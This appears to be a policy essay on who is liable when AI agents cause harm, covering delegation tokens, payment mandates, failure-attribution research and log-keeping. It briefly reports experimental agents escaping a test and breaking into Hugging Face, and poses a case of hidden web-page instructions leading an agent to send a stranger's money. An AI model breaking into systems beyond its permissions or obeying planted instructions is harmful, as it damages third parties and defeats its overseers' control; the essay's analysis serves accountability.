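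Florida had taken a different approach in June, when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging negligence and breaches of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Those claims are easier to apply to a chatbot that people use than to experimental agents that OpenAI had not released and Hugging Face had never bought. Public statements have sometimes blurred the distinction between released products and unreleased agents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, whereas California's complaint concerns agents that escaped from a test.

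Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim, and AB 316 would clearly apply. Like the café chain, it might struggle to recover purely financial losses, so its claim would be stronger if it could show damage to its systems as well as the cost of investigating.

### The developer-liability clause in the SAFE AI Act

Some members of Congress want to make it easier to hold AI developers responsible for harm to third parties. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the AI policy publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither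 proposal is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The clause fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. OpenAI was the developer, Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. If the final text required no proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would not have to find out what OpenAI's staff knew or which safeguards they had switched off. That is the best argument for the clause, because this information is hard to get. METR learned only part of it with OpenAI's cooperation, and California complains that it could not get it with a subpoena.

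Developers also have more influence than anyone else over how a model behaves when it meets an obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risks are best dealt with in the model itself, because otherwise every builder has to invent the same safeguard. A large developer can usually pay damages, whereas the small company that built an agent may not be able to.

But a developer often has no say over what its model can access. If a builder gives an agent unrestricted access to a company's bank account, or an operator ignores a series of warnings, the developer could end up paying for their decisions. Builders and operators would then have less reason to be careful. Similarly, in Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, new liability improves safety only if it falls mostly on harms that the liable company can reduce. Congress could address much of this problem by letting developers recover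 money from builders and operators who were at fault. Models that anyone can download would be harder to deal with, especially if the developer is abroad and out of reach of American courts.

The clause would not have helped in the other cases. The café chain operates the agent, so it is not a third party, and the wholesaler lost nothing. ElevenLabs' software produced the recording its customer asked for, so the New Hampshire voters could not have called this an unintended action.

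The draft also needs to specify whose intentions count. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in a web page, and an agent reads them and sends him a stranger's money. The developer and the operator did not intend the payment, but the fraudster did. If his intention counts, the clause excludes one of the most likely ways for an agent to harm a third party. If it doesn't, the developer is liable for a deliberate theft by someone it has never dealt with. That would be a heavier burden than American courts have so far placed on the makers of other tools.

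## Records that would show which party caused an agent's harm

After an AI agent causes harm, investigators need to know whose agent it was, which step went wrong and who should answer for it. These questions need different evidence. In the coffee example, a signed authorisation could connect the purchasing agent to the café chain, but it would not show why the agent ordered a 20-month supply. A detailed log might show the mistake behind the order, but not whether the chain, the builder or a tool provider had a legal duty to prevent it.

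### Who authorised the agent

Many agents log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that outside services often cannot detect this impersonation. If the chain's agent places an order through the manager's account in a web browser, the wholesaler's records attribute it to the manager, with no sign that software placed it.

A better trail would include a unique identifier for each agent. A signed delegation record would show who authorised the agent, for what and within which limits, and an action log would list what the agent received and did.

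*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding identifiers and delegation records to OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Suppose the manager asks the agent to buy the usual 300 kilograms of coffee for $4,500 and sets a limit of $5,000. The proposal covers the three tokens in this table, and the signed order and receipt would complete the record.

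| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The company that runs the manager's login | The manager's identity | Whether someone else is using her account |
| Agent's ID token | The service that registers the agent, while the agent's owner controls its secret keys | Which agent this is | How the agent will behave |
| Delegation token | The manager | Permission to buy coffee for up to $5,000 until Friday | Whether she understood what she signed |
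| Order | The agent, with its own key | The quantity and price | Why the agent chose them |
| Receipt | The wholesaler's ordering tool | What the tool received and did | Whether the tool made proper checks |

The delegation token refers to both ID tokens, which ties it to one user and one agent. The ordering tool can check the signatures, the expiry date and the limit before it accepts an order. If the agent tries to order $90,000 worth of coffee, the tool should refuse. If the tool accepts the order, the records show that the agent exceeded its authority and that the tool did not enforce a limit it had received.

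Records of who authorized an action are harder to keep when one agent delegates a task to another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving one program access to another, assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation happens only once. Newer extensions produce a token that names both the user and the user's agent. But no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain verify that the authority came from the original person.

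*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would make services check the whole chain and stop an agent from passing on more authority than it holds. The coffee agent could give a delivery-booking agent $200 of its $5,000, but not $6,000. This would limit the damage, though each agent could still misstate what the manager wanted when instructing the next one.

### Payment schemes in 2026

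In 2026, companies were already trying out one scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google developed it and then gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards, as Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. AP2 depends on "mandates", which Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes as signed credentials that record what a user has authorised an agent to do.

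A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. According to the blog No Hacks, each mandate has an open form and a closed form. The open form contains the user's conditions for an agent shopping unattended, and the closed form is tied to a final transaction. The manager could sign an open mandate on Monday, and the closed one would record what the agent bought on Tuesday.

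AP2 was still far from routine. In late July, *AP2*, by the website-analysis company Lumar, classed the protocol as being in "early pilots". DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard had completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April.

Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the FIDO Alliance's working group on how users delegate tasks to agents, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on payments. Companies of this size could spread a standard quickly, but they have an interest in whom it favours in a dispute. A payment mandate is no help when an agent does harm without buying anything, for instance by deleting files or sending messages.

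### What a valid signature proves

A delegation record travels with the request, so it is more like a signed caller ID than a traceback. It could also be more informative than an attestation, since it can name the person behind the request. But agents appear to have no equivalent of the Industry Traceback Group or of the 24-hour deadline for answering it. A wholesaler that receives a suspicious order can ask the agent's builder who the user was, but the builder can ignore the question until a court intervenes.

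The Lingo case showed that a genuine signature proves who vouched for a claim, but not that the claim was true. Similarly, a valid delegation token proves that somebody used the manager's key to approve the purchase. It does not prove that she read the terms, that nobody had taken over her laptop, or that the limit she was asked to sign matched the one the builder's software showed her. The AP2 documentation's promise of "non-repudiable proof of intent" is too strong, because cryptography can make an approval hard to forge but cannot establish what the person meant.

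Some records would help the person who caused the harm deny responsibility. If Kramer had told an agent only to warn voters about AI, his delegation record would have supported a claim that he never approved the fake Biden message.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Even when investigators know whose agents acted and have a complete log, they have to find the mistake, which may lie dozens of steps before anyone notices a problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find such mistakes. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive" step in each failure, which took them 84 hours in total.

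A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several qualify, the earliest counts. The researchers had language models look for the responsible agent and the decisive step by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. At best, the models identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent.

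Later methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one Who&When case, an agent retrieved a correct table of popular films. A second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the comparison as the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer. Across all of Who&When, it found the right step 52.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50.0 per cent that *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had reported in August.

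Results vary widely between collections. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model for this task that found the right step in 63.3 per cent of cases from the TracerTraj collection. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, used 1,140 longer failures, in which a median of 48 steps followed the decisive mistake. Their method, RCTA, found fewer than a quarter of the mistakes, compared with 13.2 per cent for the best existing method they tried.

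| Collection | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA, October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | DeFA, October 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon, August 2026 | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | RCTA, August 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The 80.3 per cent on Who&When Pro calls for some caution because the collection's creators made agents fail by inserting an error at a chosen step, which can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately, so it could not check one step against another. It still found 95 to 100 per cent of the faulty steps in two of the collection's systems. Models trained on one system's answers scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers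 added ordinary reasoning after the error. The criticism applies less to DeFA, which uses general models not trained on these answers, but its score on Who&When is a safer guide because the failures there arose naturally.

More capable models do not solve the problem by themselves. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested its method with five models and found no clear relation between a model's overall ability and its accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked Claude Opus 5 about the longer Who&When runs, and the model named the right agent 82 per cent of the time but the right step only 36 per cent. These percentages are rough because they imply a test of just 28 runs.

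These methods already help engineers decide where to look first, but they are poor evidence in court. A method that finds the right step about half the time can hardly meet even the civil standard of proof on its own.

### What a log must contain, and whose mistake counts

Better logs make it considerably easier to find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures in full, including each agent's instructions, outputs and exchanges with tools, and the design of the system. Their standard method found the right step 30 per cent of the time when given the full records, compared with 17 per cent when given only the agents' outputs. Accuracy in naming the agent rose less, from 54 to 66 per cent. Re-running the system from a suspected step, to see whether a correction would have helped, raised step accuracy to 33 per cent.

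Chen and colleagues also define the faulty step differently from Who&When. If one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of catching it but doesn't, they blame the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Who&When would blame the original mistake. In the coffee order, Who&When would therefore blame the agent that asked for too much, while Chen and colleagues would blame the tool that should have enforced the limit. Blaming the tool assumes that somebody assigned it that job.

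Experts also disagree about which steps were faulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to write code. The paper concludes that tests accepting only one answer make language models look worse than they are. That criticism is fair, but the disagreement also means that opposing parties in a lawsuit could each find a competent expert to blame a different step.

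### Measuring each party's contribution

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), and the same calculation can divide responsibility for a harm. Imagine that the parties' actions are added one at a time, and credit each party with the change its action makes. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. For party i among n parties, it is the sum of the following over every group S that does not include i:

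|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v is 1 if the group's actions are enough to cause the harm and 0 otherwise.

Suppose agent A misreads its instructions and orders 6,000 kilograms of coffee. Payment tool B does not check the order against the $5,000 limit. A also consults C, an exchange-rate service, whose figure is correct and makes no difference. The harm would not have happened if A had read its instructions correctly or B had checked the limit.

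| Order of arrival | Party that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | B |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | B |
| C, B, A | A |

A and B each complete the harm in three of the six orders, and C never does. The Shapley values are therefore one half, one half and zero.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a different measure, the degree of responsibility, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). For a party whose action was among the causes, it is:

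1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's action. A party that was not a cause scores zero. In the coffee case, correcting A's error would have prevented the harm without any other change, so k is zero and A's degree is 1. The same is true of B, and C scores 0. These degrees add up to two, so nobody could use them directly to divide a bill.

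But the degree of responsibility distinguishes cases that the Shapley value treats alike. If either A's or B's fault alone had been enough to cause the harm, the Shapley values would still be one half each. The degrees of responsibility would fall from 1 to one half, because A's fault makes a difference only if B's is absent, and vice versa. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of one sixth, since five others would have to switch before one vote decided the result. If she wins 6–5, each of her supporters has a degree of 1.

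Neither number shows whether anyone broke a duty. Payment tool B's contract might have required it to enforce spending limits, or only to pass payments on. Its Shapley value is one half in both cases, but only the first involves an obvious breach. Kramer and Lingo were both necessary for any call that Lingo carried, so the Shapley value would give them equal shares, though few people would think them equally to blame.

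The result also depends on whom the analyst includes. If the chain's bank could have stopped the payment with a fraud check, its omission was necessary too, and A, B and the bank each get one third. Adding others who might have intervened shrinks every share, so a defendant would want a long list. To decide which omissions to count, the analyst has to ask what each party ought to have done, which is the question the calculation was supposed to help answer.

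The coffee example is also unusually simple because everyone knows what would have happened without each fault. An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so investigators would have to estimate the outcomes from repeated trials. With ten parties, there are 1,024 possible groups to consider.

### The proposal for explicit provenance

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) want companies to produce records they could use to calculate responsibility. They use "provenance" to mean a traceable history of how each component and decision contributed to an outcome. The records would have to make contributions measurable, link them to the people behind each component, and be available soon enough for someone to stop a harmful run.

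Hu and colleagues measure causal contribution by comparing two probabilities:

contribution = chance of the harm as events happened − chance of the harm without the party's relevant decisions

Unlike the Shapley value, their assignment of responsibility also considers what a party knew or should have known. A party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that had the power to close the gap and did not.

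In the coffee case, A and B each have a contribution of 1, since removing either fault would have prevented the harm. If both makers could have foreseen the harm and no institution was at fault, they share responsibility equally. If B's maker could not have known about the limit, its share falls to zero. The formula does not determine how to divide that share between A's maker and institutions.

Adding foreseeability brings the measure closer to negligence law, but it still doesn't account for whether a company took reasonable precautions. If a company foresaw a harm, took every reasonable precaution and still contributed to it, a court might find that the company had done nothing wrong, but Hu and colleagues would always give it some responsibility.

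Hu and colleagues built monitors that read an agent's steps as it works and estimate the risk of failure. In tests on web tasks, one warning sign was a badly aimed search query, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through and carried an estimated failure risk of 51 per cent. The researchers trace this to the developer of the search skill, who had failed to specify its boundaries. The monitor shows that runs with such queries often fail, which is a good reason to pause the agent but does not establish what the developer should have specified. The monitors may therefore be more useful for preventing harm than for assigning responsibility afterwards.

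### Privacy, storage and missing logs

Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 identified a conflict between tracing errors and protecting privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. It suggests giving people access only to the parts they need and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. AP2's separate mandates apply a similar idea, since the merchant does not need to see the customer's payment details.

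A full log of an agent's run can be mostly repetition, because agents often reread their whole history at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 words, a log that copies the full input each time will contain about 5 million words, or roughly 30 megabytes. A company with a million such runs a day would have to store 30 terabytes daily. Saving each message once, with a list of the messages the agent saw at each step, would cut this to less than one terabyte. Protecting the logs and finding people to examine them would probably cost more than storing them.

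Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that record-keeping favours large companies and may delay useful products. They reply that lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does, and compare this with public resistance to self-driving cars. That may be true for hospitals and banks, but it is less convincing for a small developer whose customers have never asked for an audit trail.

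A harder problem is that the party under suspicion often holds the logs, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. A company could make later tampering detectable by sending an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry as it is created. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the entry's contents, but it no longer matches if someone edits the entry. It cannot show that the original entry was accurate or that the company recorded everything, so investigators would still need to compare the agent's log with the logs of the services the agent contacted, much as phone investigators compare a call's signature with the carriers' replies.

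Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can switch logging off. The services the agent contacts may still have records, and they could refuse any agent without a delegation record. But an agent using an ordinary web browser can look like a person, and an agent that breaks in, as OpenAI's agents did, doesn't need the service's permission. Delegation records are therefore most useful for mistakes and disputes among parties willing to identify themselves.

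### Who would have to keep the records

Hu and colleagues call for action from everyone involved, including developers, platforms and companies that use agents, but a legal duty has to fall on a specific party. Each party should record what it can see. The operator would keep the delegation record, the builder would log the agent's steps, and the tool provider would keep the requests it received and the answers it returned. A model vendor could record the model's inputs and outputs only if it runs the model itself.

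The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The café chain's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require anyone to log its steps. Data protection law also limits what companies may log and bars them from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

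Liability rules can encourage manufacturers to keep records without specifically requiring it, but they can also discourage it. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce. This gives a manufacturer good reason to hand over its logs. But the order covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so one that never kept a log has nothing to disclose. Legislators could close this gap by requiring manufacturers to keep logs and extending the presumption to those that don't.
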